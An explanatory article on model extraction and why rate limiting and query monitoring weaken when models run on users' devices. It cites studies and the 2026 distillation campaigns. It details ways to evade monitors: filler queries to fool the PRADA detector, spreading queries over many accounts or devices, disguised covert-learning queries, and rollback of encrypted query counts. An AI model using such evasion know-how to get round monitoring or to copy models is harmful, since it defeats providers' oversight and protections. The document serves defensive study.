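# Why rate limits and query monitoring are hard to apply to machine-learning models that run on the user's device

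## What are rate limits and query monitoring meant to stop, and what is an on-device model?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's behaviour or parameters without permission. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A developer sets them by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model gives good answers on a large collection of examples. Companies often keep the parameters secret, but someone who has never seen them can still send the model inputs, record the outputs, and train a second model to reproduce those outputs.

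Companies that run a model on their own computers and offer access over the internet have two common defences against this. Each input a user sends to the model, for which it returns an output, is called a query. Rate limiting, also called throttling, caps the number of queries a user may make in a given time. Query monitoring examines a user's queries, singly or as a series, for signs of extraction. Both work at the endpoint, the provider's network address through which every query passes.

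An on-device model runs on the user's own hardware, such as a phone, laptop, car or battery-powered sensor, so it needs no endpoint.

### Extraction by queries

The attack has a compact formal description, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, set out in two formulas. Let $f$ stand for the original model. The attacker first chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$: photographs if $f$ sorts images, invented loan applicants if $f$ scores credit. The attacker sends each input to the model and stores the answer $f(x_i)$. The pairs make up a data set

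$$D=\{(x_i, f(x_i)) : i=1,\dots,N\}, \qquad N \le B,$$

where $B$ is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can make before money, time or access runs out. (The same term also serves for the number an attacker needs to make to build a useful copy.) The attacker then trains a new model on $D$. This copy is the surrogate model $\hat f$:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f'(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big).$$

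The loss function $\ell$ measures how much two answers differ, and the formula selects the candidate model $f'$ whose answers have the smallest total difference from the original's. In practice, training adjusts the surrogate's parameters in small steps that reduce this sum. A developer who trains a model from scratch solves much the same problem, with the correct answer in place of $f(x_i)$. Correct answers can be expensive because people may have to write them by hand, whereas the attacker gets a substitute for each one by querying the original model.

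How much an attacker learns from a query depends on the form of the answer. If an image model returns only the word "cat", the attacker learns which side of a decision boundary the picture is on. If it returns "cat, 52 per cent; fox, 47 per cent", the attacker also learns that the picture is close to the boundary. Attackers can further reduce the number of queries they need by working in rounds, using the answers from one round to choose the inputs for the next, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes.

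An attacker can judge a surrogate by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, and its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the original misjudges 10 pictures out of 100 and the surrogate misjudges 10 different ones, both have an accuracy of 90 per cent, but they disagree on 20 pictures, so the surrogate's fidelity is 80 per cent. A surrogate that repeats the original's 10 mistakes exactly has the same accuracy but a fidelity of 100 per cent.

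The measure that matters depends on why the attacker wants the copy. A competitor who wants a working product without paying for data, staff and computing time needs accuracy, and has little reason to copy the model's mistakes. Trading and credit-scoring models are obvious targets for this kind of copying, and a rival or an applicant may also learn the lender's criteria from a copied credit model.

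Fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to attack the original. The attacker can inspect every parameter of the copy and search for inputs it misjudges for as long as they like. If the copy shares the original's mistakes, many of those inputs will fool the original too. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who rebuilds a car's object-detection model and uses the copy to work out alterations to traffic signs that would fool the original. A copy can also help an attacker infer private facts about the original's training data.

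Device security researchers have given theft much attention. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences and about a quarter of the attack papers concerned intellectual property.

### Why the defences aim at the number of queries

A provider that hosts its model has little control over most of the attack. The attacker chooses the inputs, trains the surrogate on their own computer, and decides when the copy is good enough. But the provider can influence $N$, the number of answers the attacker collects, and how much information each answer contains.

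Rate limiting slows the growth of $N$, the number of queries an attacker has made. If a useful surrogate takes 100,000 queries, an account capped at 1,000 a day needs 100 days to collect them, during which the provider may replace the model or the attacker may lose interest. Query monitoring is meant to keep $N$ small by identifying the attacker early, so that the provider can close the account at, say, query 5,000, while the surrogate is still poor. Both defences make a good copy harder to obtain, though not impossible, because fewer queries generally produce a worse copy.

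Rate limits and query monitoring also depend on a count or record of queries that the attacker cannot alter or bypass. At an endpoint, the provider can keep one with little extra work, since the computer that answers each query can also log it.

### Why providers put models on devices

Despite that convenience, a provider may move a model off its own servers to reduce delay. A query to a hosted model has to cross a network and the answer has to come back, which can take too long for a car that is looking for pedestrians. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on models for phones, reports that phone users tolerate even less waiting than other users. Moving the model onto the device also saves bandwidth, because a camera or an industrial sensor that sends all its raw data to a server fills the network.

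In its June 2026 account of the models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, Apple puts privacy first among the reasons for running models on the device. For some providers, the law decides whether a model runs on the device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that regulations in health care and finance often restrict the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers.

An on-device model also works without a connection, and it costs the provider nothing per query. This saving matters most for agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete one task. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presents the start-up's language model, which is compressed to fit a phone. It argues that an agent may make hundreds of calls for a single job, and that the marginal cost of those calls falls to zero once the model is local. PrismML is promoting its own product, and the calls still drain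 the user's battery, but the provider does save money. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) likewise says that Apple could lower its server costs by running larger models on its phones.

The drawbacks of on-device models, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, are poorer scalability, more maintenance and tighter restrictions on the kind of model a provider can use. For extraction, the reasons in favour matter more, because the provider never sees a query that stays on the phone for privacy, speed or cost.

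### What the holder of the device can see

A person with black-box access to a model sees only its inputs and outputs, while a person with white-box access also sees its parameters. A hosted model is normally a black box because its parameters stay on the provider's computers. An on-device model can be either, and the number of queries matters for extraction only if the model is a black box.

PrismML deliberately made Bonsai 27B a white-box model by releasing it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download, use and modify it, so nobody has a reason to reconstruct it from its answers. A company that hides a model file inside an app intends the model to be a black box, but it is white-box to anyone who finds and reads the file.

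Apple's larger on-device model is a black box that runs on the user's own machine. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) introduced a software framework that gives app developers direct access to an Apple model on the device. With macOS 27, according to *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026), any script on a suitable Mac can query the larger model with a short typed command. Apple's licence forbids decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering its software, so Simon opened no model file and left the system's protection switched on. He could still use tools that come with the Mac to see what the model reads from disk, how much memory it holds and how much power it draws. A customer of a hosted model cannot see this on the provider's machines.

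Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of distributed computing, call this middle position grey-box access and consider it the usual one for attacks on devices. The attacker lacks the parameters but knows something beyond the model's answers, such as its structure, or has a side channel, which is information leaked through timing, power use or electromagnetic emission. Any of this information can help the attacker achieve more with the same number of queries.

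### From phones to microcontrollers

Devices described as having "limited resources" vary widely. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference on the smallest ones, sorts devices into three overlapping classes. Traditional Internet of Things devices mostly collect data and forward it to a server, so they still rely on a hosted model. EdgeML devices, such as phones, run models themselves and have gigabytes of working memory. TinyML devices also run models themselves, but on a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor used in sensors and appliances.

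The figures below come from the survey, except for the last column, which divides the phone's working memory by that of each device.

| Device | Working memory | Storage | Clock speed | Phone's memory is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S24 (phone) | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz | – |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W (microcontroller board) | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz | 8,000 times |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI (microcontroller board) | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz | 12,500 times |
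| DISCO-F746NG (microcontroller board) | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz | about 23,500 times |

Huckelberry and colleagues describe TinyML devices as having two to three orders of magnitude less memory and computing power than ordinary devices. Their table shows a wider gap for memory, about four orders of magnitude between the phone and the smaller boards, and a much narrower one for clock speed, where the phone is 15 to 27 times faster. Memory is therefore the tighter constraint for anything that has to keep records. These devices have little memory because more would draw more power, and a wearable health monitor or factory sensor may have to run for a long time on a small battery. At one byte per parameter, 1 MB of storage holds fewer than a million parameters, since the program also needs space.

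Apple's on-device models have meanwhile grown. Its 2025 model had about 3 billion parameters. In June 2026 Apple described a second one with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The full model is stored in flash, which has plenty of room. For each prompt, a small part of the network selects the groups of parameters that suit the request, and the device loads them into working memory alongside a set that stays there permanently. The selection is made once per prompt because flash is too slow to supply new parameters for every word.

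PrismML took a different approach in July 2026 with Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 27 billion parameters occupy about 54 GB. PrismML's smallest version uses slightly more than one bit per parameter and occupies 3.9 GB, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro with all the parameters in use. Even in the company's own tests, compression lowered the average score over 15 benchmarks from 85.0 to 76.1 and the score for using software tools from 80 to 66.

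The chip maker Qualcomm claims that phones with its newest processor can run models with 30 billion parameters (HotHardware, *Qualcomm’s NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones*). These are mixture-of-experts models, which keep many specialised sub-networks on the device and run only a few of them for each request. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ на 30 млрд параметров теперь помещается в смартфоне*, a Russian news report on the chip, that a model's architecture, compression and active memory use affect its quality and speed at least as much as its number of parameters.

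A model can use only part of a phone's memory, because the operating system and other apps need some too. According to PrismML, an iPhone with 12 GB has about 6 GB available for a model, which must hold both the model and its intermediate results. Separate Concerns reports that on phones with 8 GB, an app can rely on only about 2 GB, and the system may shut it down if it uses much more. Any defence that runs alongside the model has to fit in the same memory.

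### Scarce resources and lost control

A provider who wants to carry rate limits and query monitoring over to a device meets two obstacles, and they have different causes.

One obstacle is limited memory. A detector that looks for a pattern across many queries has to keep a record of earlier ones. If it keeps a 32-byte fingerprint of each of the last 100,000 queries, the log takes 3.2 MB. A phone can easily store that, but it would exceed the DISCO-F746NG's working memory and storage combined, even without the model.

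The other obstacle is that the provider doesn't control the device. A new phone with 12 GB of memory has space for the log, but it belongs to the user, who may be the attacker. That person may be able to delete the log, restore the phone to an earlier state, or take the model out of the app and run it where nothing counts the queries. Adding memory to the phone would not change who can delete the log. Memory can also be the only obstacle, as with a microcontroller inside a locked machine on the provider's own premises, which has little memory but remains under the provider's control.

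## How do these defences work when the provider runs the endpoint?

Attackers can get round both rate limits and query monitoring even at an endpoint, where the provider can log every query. A provider that moves its model to a device therefore gives up imperfect protection, and any defence on the device should be compared with that protection.

*Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, describes extraction as relatively easy when the provider has no safeguards such as access controls or query limits.

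### Rate limiting with a token bucket

Many services limit queries with an algorithm called a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds at most $C$ tokens and refills at $r$ tokens a minute. Each query removes one token, and the server refuses queries while the bucket is empty.

The server doesn't have to keep adding tokens. It stores two numbers for each account: the tokens $b$ left after the last answered query, and the time $t_0$ of that query. When a new query arrives at time $t$, the server works out how many tokens the bucket holds now:

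$$b' = \min\big(C,\; b + r\,(t - t_0)\big).$$

If $b'$ is at least 1, the server answers and stores $b'-1$ and $t$. Otherwise it returns an error and leaves both stored numbers unchanged.

Suppose the bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 10 a minute. A user with a full bucket who sends 120 queries at once gets 100 answers and 20 errors. Three minutes later the bucket holds 30 tokens. The capacity $C$ allows the short bursts that honest users need, and the refill rate $r$ limits the long-run query rate. Over $T$ minutes an account can collect at most $C + rT$ answers, which comes to 14,500 in the first day.

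This calculation holds only if the server can match each query to the right user's bucket, and if the user cannot change the clock or the stored count, or reach the model by another route. A provider that runs the endpoint controls the clock, the count and the route. Identity is the weak point, because one person can open several accounts. With $K$ accounts, the attacker's limit rises to $K(C + rT)$.

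### How many queries a copy takes

Whether 14,500 queries a day is a strict limit depends on the attack. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on image classifiers and found that the number of queries needed depends heavily on which pictures the attacker already has. One target was a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten categories.

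The most efficient attack, based on a training method called MixMatch, needs photographs of the same kind as the model's training data. The attacker has the model label 8,000 of them and trains the surrogate on these and 8,000 unlabelled ones. The Knockoff attack uses photographs from an unrelated collection and needs more. An attacker with no photographs can generate synthetic images, as in the DataFree attack, but needs millions of queries.

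A provider can also make extraction easier by giving fuller answers. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, studied services that explain their decisions. For example, a service that refuses a loan also returns a counterfactual, a similar applicant whom the model would have approved. Each query gives the attacker two examples, one on either side of the decision boundary. With 250 queries, their surrogate models reached a fidelity of about 90 per cent or more on three tasks: predicting income, reoffending and credit default. Extraction without the explanations did worse on all three, even with 1,192 to 8,059 queries.

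The table below applies the example token bucket to these attacks. The query counts and fidelities come from the two papers. The times are calculated, assuming each bucket starts full.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Queries | Fidelity | Time with 1 account | Time with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals (income model) | Realistic personal records | 250 | 92% | 15 minutes | none |
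| MixMatch (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of the right kind | 8,000 | 92% | 13 hours | none |
| Knockoff (CIFAR-10) | Unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 89% | 2 days | 20 minutes |
| DataFree (CIFAR-10) | Synthetic images | 20 million | 88% | 3.8 years | 14 days |

A rate limit works well against an attacker with one account and no suitable data. But to make the 250-query attack last a month, the provider would have to limit each account to about eight queries a day, which few honest customers would accept. The models in these experiments are small by current standards, so the query counts show how much attacks differ but don't predict how many queries it would take to copy a large commercial model.

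### PRADA: looking for unnatural distances

If a provider can't slow an attacker down enough, it can try to recognise the attack. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that researchers still use as a baseline. It measures how far apart an account's queries lie, rather than classifying single queries as malicious or not.

The distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, come close to a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between honest users' queries to follow a similar distribution. But many extraction attacks start with a few real images and generate variants of them in steps of a chosen size. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.25, the new image lies exactly 7 units from the old one ($0.25 \times \sqrt{784}$). Hundreds of such images produce a spike at 7 instead of the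 expected bell curve.

For each new query $x$ from an account, PRADA does the following:

1. The model classifies $x$. Call the predicted class $c$.
2. The detector measures the distance from $x$ to every query it has retained for class $c$. It adds the smallest of these distances, $d_{\min}$, to a list $D$ that covers all classes. For images it uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.
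3. If $d_{\min}$ exceeds a threshold $T_c$, the detector retains $x$ for later comparisons. It then recalculates $T_c$ as the mean minus the standard deviation of the smallest distances recorded for the retained queries, but never lowers it. Close variants of earlier queries therefore don't fill the memory.
4. Once $D$ has more than 100 entries, the detector drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest fit a normal distribution.
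5. If the fit is worse than a limit $\delta$, the detector raises an alarm.

The first query in a class has nothing to compare with, so the detector simply retains it and sets $T_c$ to zero. For the fourth step, Juuti and colleagues chose the Shapiro-Wilk test, because it separated honest from malicious queries better than two alternatives. Its statistic is

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\,x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

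where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar x$ is the mean distance, and the constants $a_i$ reflect how the values in a normal sample of that size should be spaced. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit.

### How early the alarm comes

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a model that reads handwritten digits and on one that recognises German traffic signs. On the digit model, PRADA detected two attacks that build variants of real images, one after 120 queries and the other after 140. A third attack, which starts with random images and then searches along the lines between them, went undetected for 5,560 queries, but it produced a very poor copy of the model.

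Even an alarm after 140 queries can come too late. Juuti and colleagues designed the more effective of the two variant-building attacks, which begins with 100 real digits. A surrogate trained on those alone scored 82.9 per cent on a measure of agreement with the original, and 102,400 queries raised the score only to 97.9 per cent. The alarm did more to hinder an attacker who wanted to fool the original model. Before the synthetic queries began, 6.5 per cent of the images altered to make the surrogate give a particular wrong answer also worked on the original, compared with 39.3 per cent at the end.

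After an alarm, the provider can return the second or third most likely class instead of blocking the account, so that the attacker trains the surrogate on wrong labels.

False alarms depend on the limit $\delta$ and on what honest users do. For the digit model, limits of 0.95 and 0.96 caught every attack tested and produced no false alarms among the simulated honest users. For the traffic-sign model, a limit of 0.87 produced no false alarms but missed the attack that Juuti and colleagues had designed. A limit of 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms in a simulation of cars approaching signs. A car sends a series of pictures of the same sign as it gets closer, so the distances between its queries are small within a series and large between series. Juuti and colleagues conceded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting.

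The detector also needs memory for the images it retains. For an honest user who sent 6,000 queries, these took up 1 to 1.9 MB on the digit model and 28 to 30 MB on the traffic-sign model. A few hundred simultaneous users would need a few gigabytes. A server has room for that, but even one user of the digit model could fill a microcontroller's working memory.

### Attacks that look like ordinary use

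An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add filler queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack. For one attack on the digit model, 1,600 useful queries needed 14,274 fillers. This is a lower bound, because the calculation assumed that fillers at the right distances were available. When the researchers tried to make them by adding random noise to images, PRADA still detected the attack.

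In *FDINet*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on a later detector, which examines the model's internal activations. An attacker who wanted 50,000 useful answers had to send 252 to 581 per cent more queries to avoid detection. These filler queries make a rate limit more effective, since each one also uses up a token.

The Knockoff attack needs no filler because it sends real photographs, and the distances between them already look natural. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to Knockoff and to two attacks that work without real data. To show this, the paper compares the distances for honest queries with those for Knockoff queries, which were pictures of clothing sent to a digit model and photographs from a different collection sent to a CIFAR-10 model.

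A provider might instead look for pictures that don't belong to the model's task, such as the pictures of clothing sent to the digit model. That works only if attackers lack suitable pictures. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), most defences still rely on this assumption. It fails for the MixMatch attack, because the attacker sends the same kind of photographs as an honest customer.

### Comparing fingerprints of queries

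Some detectors save space by storing a compressed form of each query, or fingerprint. PRADA's retained traffic-sign images average 9.3 KB each, about 290 times the size of a 32-byte fingerprint. An ordinary cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can't identify similar images because changing one pixel changes the whole code. Detectors can instead use a neural network that gives similar images similar codes, or hash many small pieces of an image separately and count how many match an earlier query. A long run of close matches triggers an alert.

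Detectors that look for similar queries are suited to attacks that send many versions of the same picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a user's query history to detect a search for an input that the model misjudges. In such a search, the attacker repeatedly alters a picture and watches how the model's answer changes. Juuti and colleagues calculated that one search takes several thousand queries on their digit model and several hundred on their traffic-sign model. An attacker who copies a model by querying it with 30,000 different photographs sends few closely matching queries, so similarity is much weaker evidence of copying.

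### Making suspicious queries expensive

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrated proof of work, which requires users to solve a puzzle that takes computing time before they can read the model's answer. The puzzle gets harder for accounts whose queries reveal more than usual about the model.

To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider trains a group of models on its own data, 250 for digits and 50 for CIFAR-10, and has them vote on the answer. The more they disagree, the higher the query's score. The server adds up an account's scores and compares the total with the total expected from an honest user after the same number of queries. The user must solve a puzzle, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the gap between the two totals.

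In the puzzle, the server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending that gives the whole string a hash beginning with $k$ zero bits. It can find one only by trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, or about 1,000 for $k=10$ and about a million for $k=20$. The server can check the solution with a single hash, and it has to store only one number per account between queries.

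Dziedzic and colleagues describe the extra work as up to 100 times for attackers and up to twice for ordinary users, though their detailed results vary more. An honest user who sent 10,000 digits waited 84 seconds, compared with 74 without the defence. A Knockoff attacker who sent the same number of unrelated photographs needed 21,283 seconds (nearly six hours), about 290 times that baseline. Six hours on one computer would still deter few companies.

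The scheme hardly slowed MixMatch, the attack that produced the most accurate surrogate in the CIFAR-10 tests, at 91.7 per cent. The attack took 163 seconds, compared with 132 without the scheme. The attacker's pictures resembled an honest user's, so the voting models agreed on them about as often and the puzzles stayed easy.

### Spreading queries over many accounts

PRADA and calibrated proof of work both keep a history for each account. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested PRADA against an attacker who uses several accounts. They attacked a digit model with 2,500 queries and set PRADA to start testing an account after 50 queries.

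When the malicious queries came from one account, PRADA flagged 46.2 per cent of them and no honest ones. The researchers then spread the same 2,500 queries in rotation across 400 accounts. Each account sent six or seven, too few for PRADA to start its test, so it flagged nothing. Just over 50 accounts would have been enough to keep each one below the number of queries that starts the test.

The obvious remedy is to pool the queries of all accounts. When Schwarzer and colleagues did this, PRADA flagged 83.1 per cent of the malicious queries, again without a false alarm. But when they mixed in ordinary queries so that only 1 in 100 was malicious, 99 out of 100 alarms were false, the same proportion as if PRADA had flagged every query.

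The attackers in the simulation sent the ordinary queries themselves, so an alarm that the researchers counted as false could still have pointed to an attacker's account. Sending 99 ordinary queries for every useful one also turns an attack of 2,500 queries into one of 250,000, which costs money and uses up tokens. On a busy commercial service, though, honest customers already send plenty of ordinary queries for an attacker to hide among.

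Proof of work has a similar problem, because an attacker with many accounts can keep the excess on each one small. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker would still have to solve puzzles for every account. They also suggest setting the amount of work for each query independently of the account, but leave testing this to future work.

### Queries that no efficient monitor can interpret

Better statistics might close some of these gaps, but for certain kinds of model there is a theoretical limit. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that someone can learn a function by querying it while an observer who sees every query and answer gains nothing useful. More precisely, the observer could have produced an indistinguishable record from random examples of the function, without knowing what the learner was after. The result holds for observers with realistic computing power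 and assumes that a mathematical problem called learning parity with noise is hard.

The basic trick is to disguise each query. Take a function $f$ that adds up a secret selection of the input's bits and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, this function satisfies

$$f(a \oplus b) = f(a) \oplus f(b),$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Suppose an attacker wants to know $f(1000)$, which reveals whether the first bit belongs to the selection. The attacker first asks for the answers to two random inputs, 0110 and 1011. Combining these two with 1000 gives 0101, and the attacker sends that. The answer is $f(1000) \oplus f(0110) \oplus f(1011)$, and since the attacker knows the last two terms, $f(1000)$ follows.

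In this small example, an observer could find the combination by trying every possibility. The full method uses many random inputs and adds a little random noise to each disguised query, which makes finding the combination as hard as solving the underlying problem. The attacker, who chose the combination, can still recover useful answers.

Canetti and Karchmer constructed such methods for noisy versions of these parity functions and for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, but not for neural networks. The disguised queries also look like random strings, which would stand out in a service whose customers send photographs. PRADA might still not detect them, because Juuti and colleagues included images of random pixels in their simulated honest traffic, and the distances between those images fitted the bell curve well.

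The proof concerns what an observer can infer from queries and answers. A provider can also count the queries, and it usually knows who paid for them and where they came from.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

That additional information mattered in the largest extraction campaigns that companies have described. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms of service forbade what it alleges these companies did.

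Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 per account, which the example token bucket would allow in about an hour. The company attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

According to Anthropic, the three companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers, much as Schwarzer and colleagues did in their simulation. The networks also spread their traffic between Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so users may be able to reach even a hosted model in more than one way.

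In one example from Anthropic, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless by itself, but the company saw a pattern when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek, accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their queries. To identify the companies behind the traffic, Anthropic compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It says some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity on their platforms.

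Anthropic says it found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic also used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. OpenAI has made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. In its post, Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate or say how many exchanges each campaign had completed before the company noticed it.

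Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and has tightened identity checks for the educational, research and start-up programmes that attackers most often exploited. It shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. It can also ban accounts, but it reports that reseller networks replace each banned account with a new one.

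## Why can the device not simply enforce the limit itself?

A provider could easily build a token bucket into the app that contains the model. But the bucket relies on the path each query takes, the account's identity, the stored count and the clock. By default, the provider controls none of these on an attacker's phone or sensor.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how to stop them from reading files above their clearance. Anderson assumed the attacker would be a legitimate user who could write and run programs on the machine, so a locked door or a password would not help.

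His solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. A rate limit is a very simple case with one rule, which allows a query if the user has a token left.

Anderson required that every request go through the mechanism, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for analysts to test completely. He argued that occasional testing was not enough, because a system's security was still unknown even if a team of hired attackers had failed to break into it.

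He showed how an existing computer, the HIS 635, failed these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register check switched off, so some requests bypassed the check. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it.

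A rate limit inside a phone app has a similar weakness. The token bucket is small enough to test, but it depends on the operating system to provide the time and store the count. The operating system is therefore part of the mechanism, and modern operating systems are far larger than the one Anderson rejected.

A microcontroller's entire program may be small enough to examine, but the device is easier to tamper with. Huckelberry and colleagues used a standard severity scale to rate attacks on these devices. They rated memory flashing, in which someone holding the device overwrites its memory, as low in complexity and needing no special privileges, and model extraction as high in complexity. Manufacturers can block the exposed interfaces that memory flashing uses by switching on safeguards built into the microcontroller.

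Anderson stated that his concept assumed the system had identified every user and that physical security protected the computer, its storage media and its terminals. A provider's data centre can meet both conditions, but a provider who ships a model to phones has no physical protection and may not know who the users are.

### A check inside the app

An app with a built-in limit checks the number of past queries before each new one and refuses to run the model once the cap is reached. An attacker who controls the device can edit the app so that it never refuses, which may take changing only a single instruction, or write a new program that calls the model directly. The provider can have the app check whether it has been altered, but the attacker can edit that check too, because it also runs on the device.

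A check in the app therefore limits only people who run the app unaltered. Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *MLCapsule* that a provider who simply places a model on a customer's machine gives that customer unlimited queries. One of their concerns was lost revenue. At the time, Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 queries to its image-recognition service, so 50,000 queries would have cost an attacker $75. That would not have deterred a company, but an attacker who has the model on a device does not pay even this small charge.

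Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *SODA*, likewise assumed that query limits don't restrict someone who can use the model offline. They built a detector that runs on the device alongside the model. It is based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary data but reconstructs unusual data poorly. A run of poorly reconstructed queries suggests misuse. In their tests, the detector recognised misuse with 89 per cent accuracy in fewer than 50 queries.

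The test excluded attackers who can inspect the memory of a running program or extract its code. Someone with full control of a phone or computer can often do both, and can then remove the detector. The result is still useful for defending against less skilled attackers. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a bank app whose model chooses credit card offers, and a customer who tries many invented profiles to find the most profitable one. That customer may never think of editing the app.

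### One attacker with many devices

Even if nobody alters the app, each device can track only its own queries. An attacker who needs 50,000 answers can collect 500 from each of 100 devices. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, every device would stay below its limit, and the attacker could finish in one day.

When attackers spread queries over many accounts at an endpoint, the provider can still pool its records. If they spread 50,000 queries over 100 offline devices instead, no log contains all of them. A detector on each device also has few queries to analyze. PRADA, for example, would never start its test if an attacker sent 100 queries from each of 500 devices.

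The attacker can combine answers from different devices because they run the same model. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation lists three versions of its on-device model so far, each tied to particular operating system releases. An attacker can treat answers from phones with the same release and model variant as if they came from a single phone.

Buying a hundred phones to get around a per-device limit is expensive, though a hundred microcontroller boards cost much less. The attacker may not need to buy any of them. If the limit counts installations, the attacker can install the app 100 times on one phone and be counted as 100 devices. The provider could count serial numbers instead, but an altered app can report a false one.

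An attacker could also use other people's devices. A popular app could send a few hundred queries to the built-in language model on each customer's phone and pass the answers to its developer. The phone's owner might notice only slightly higher battery use. In this case the attacker doesn't control the operating system, so a limit enforced there can help.

### Restoring an old count

A limit has to survive a restart, so the device must keep its count of queries in permanent storage. If the app stores the count in an ordinary file, the attacker can delete the file, reinstall the app or reset the whole device. The count then starts again at zero, as it does for a new customer.

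Encryption stops the attacker from reading the count or writing a false one, but not from copying the file. Suppose the app allows 1,000 queries and then stops:

1. The attacker copies the encrypted file while the count is still zero.
2. The attacker makes 1,000 queries, and the app refuses the next one.
3. The attacker replaces the current file with the old copy. The app decrypts it, confirms that it is genuine, and finds a count of zero.

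Each time the attacker repeats the last two steps, they get another 1,000 answers, so 50 rounds yield 50,000. In this rollback attack, the old file passes every authenticity check because the app wrote it.

Hanzlik and colleagues describe the same weakness in SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The processor encrypts the program's saved state with a key that never leaves the hardware. But the ordinary part of the computer stores the encrypted file and later returns it, and SGX alone can't check whether the file is the latest version.

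A hardware counter, a number inside a chip that software can increase but never decrease, addresses this problem. For each query, the app writes the new count and the next counter value to its file, then increases the counter, and only then gives the answer. When the app restarts, it compares the value in the file with the one on the chip. If the file was saved at counter value 0 and the chip now shows 1,000, the app rejects the file as out of date.

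The order of these steps matters because the power may fail between them. If it fails after the app has written the file but before it has increased the counter, the file will be one step ahead of the chip's counter, and the app can accept the file and increase the counter to match. An attacker gains nothing by cutting the power at that moment, because the app has not yet released the answer.

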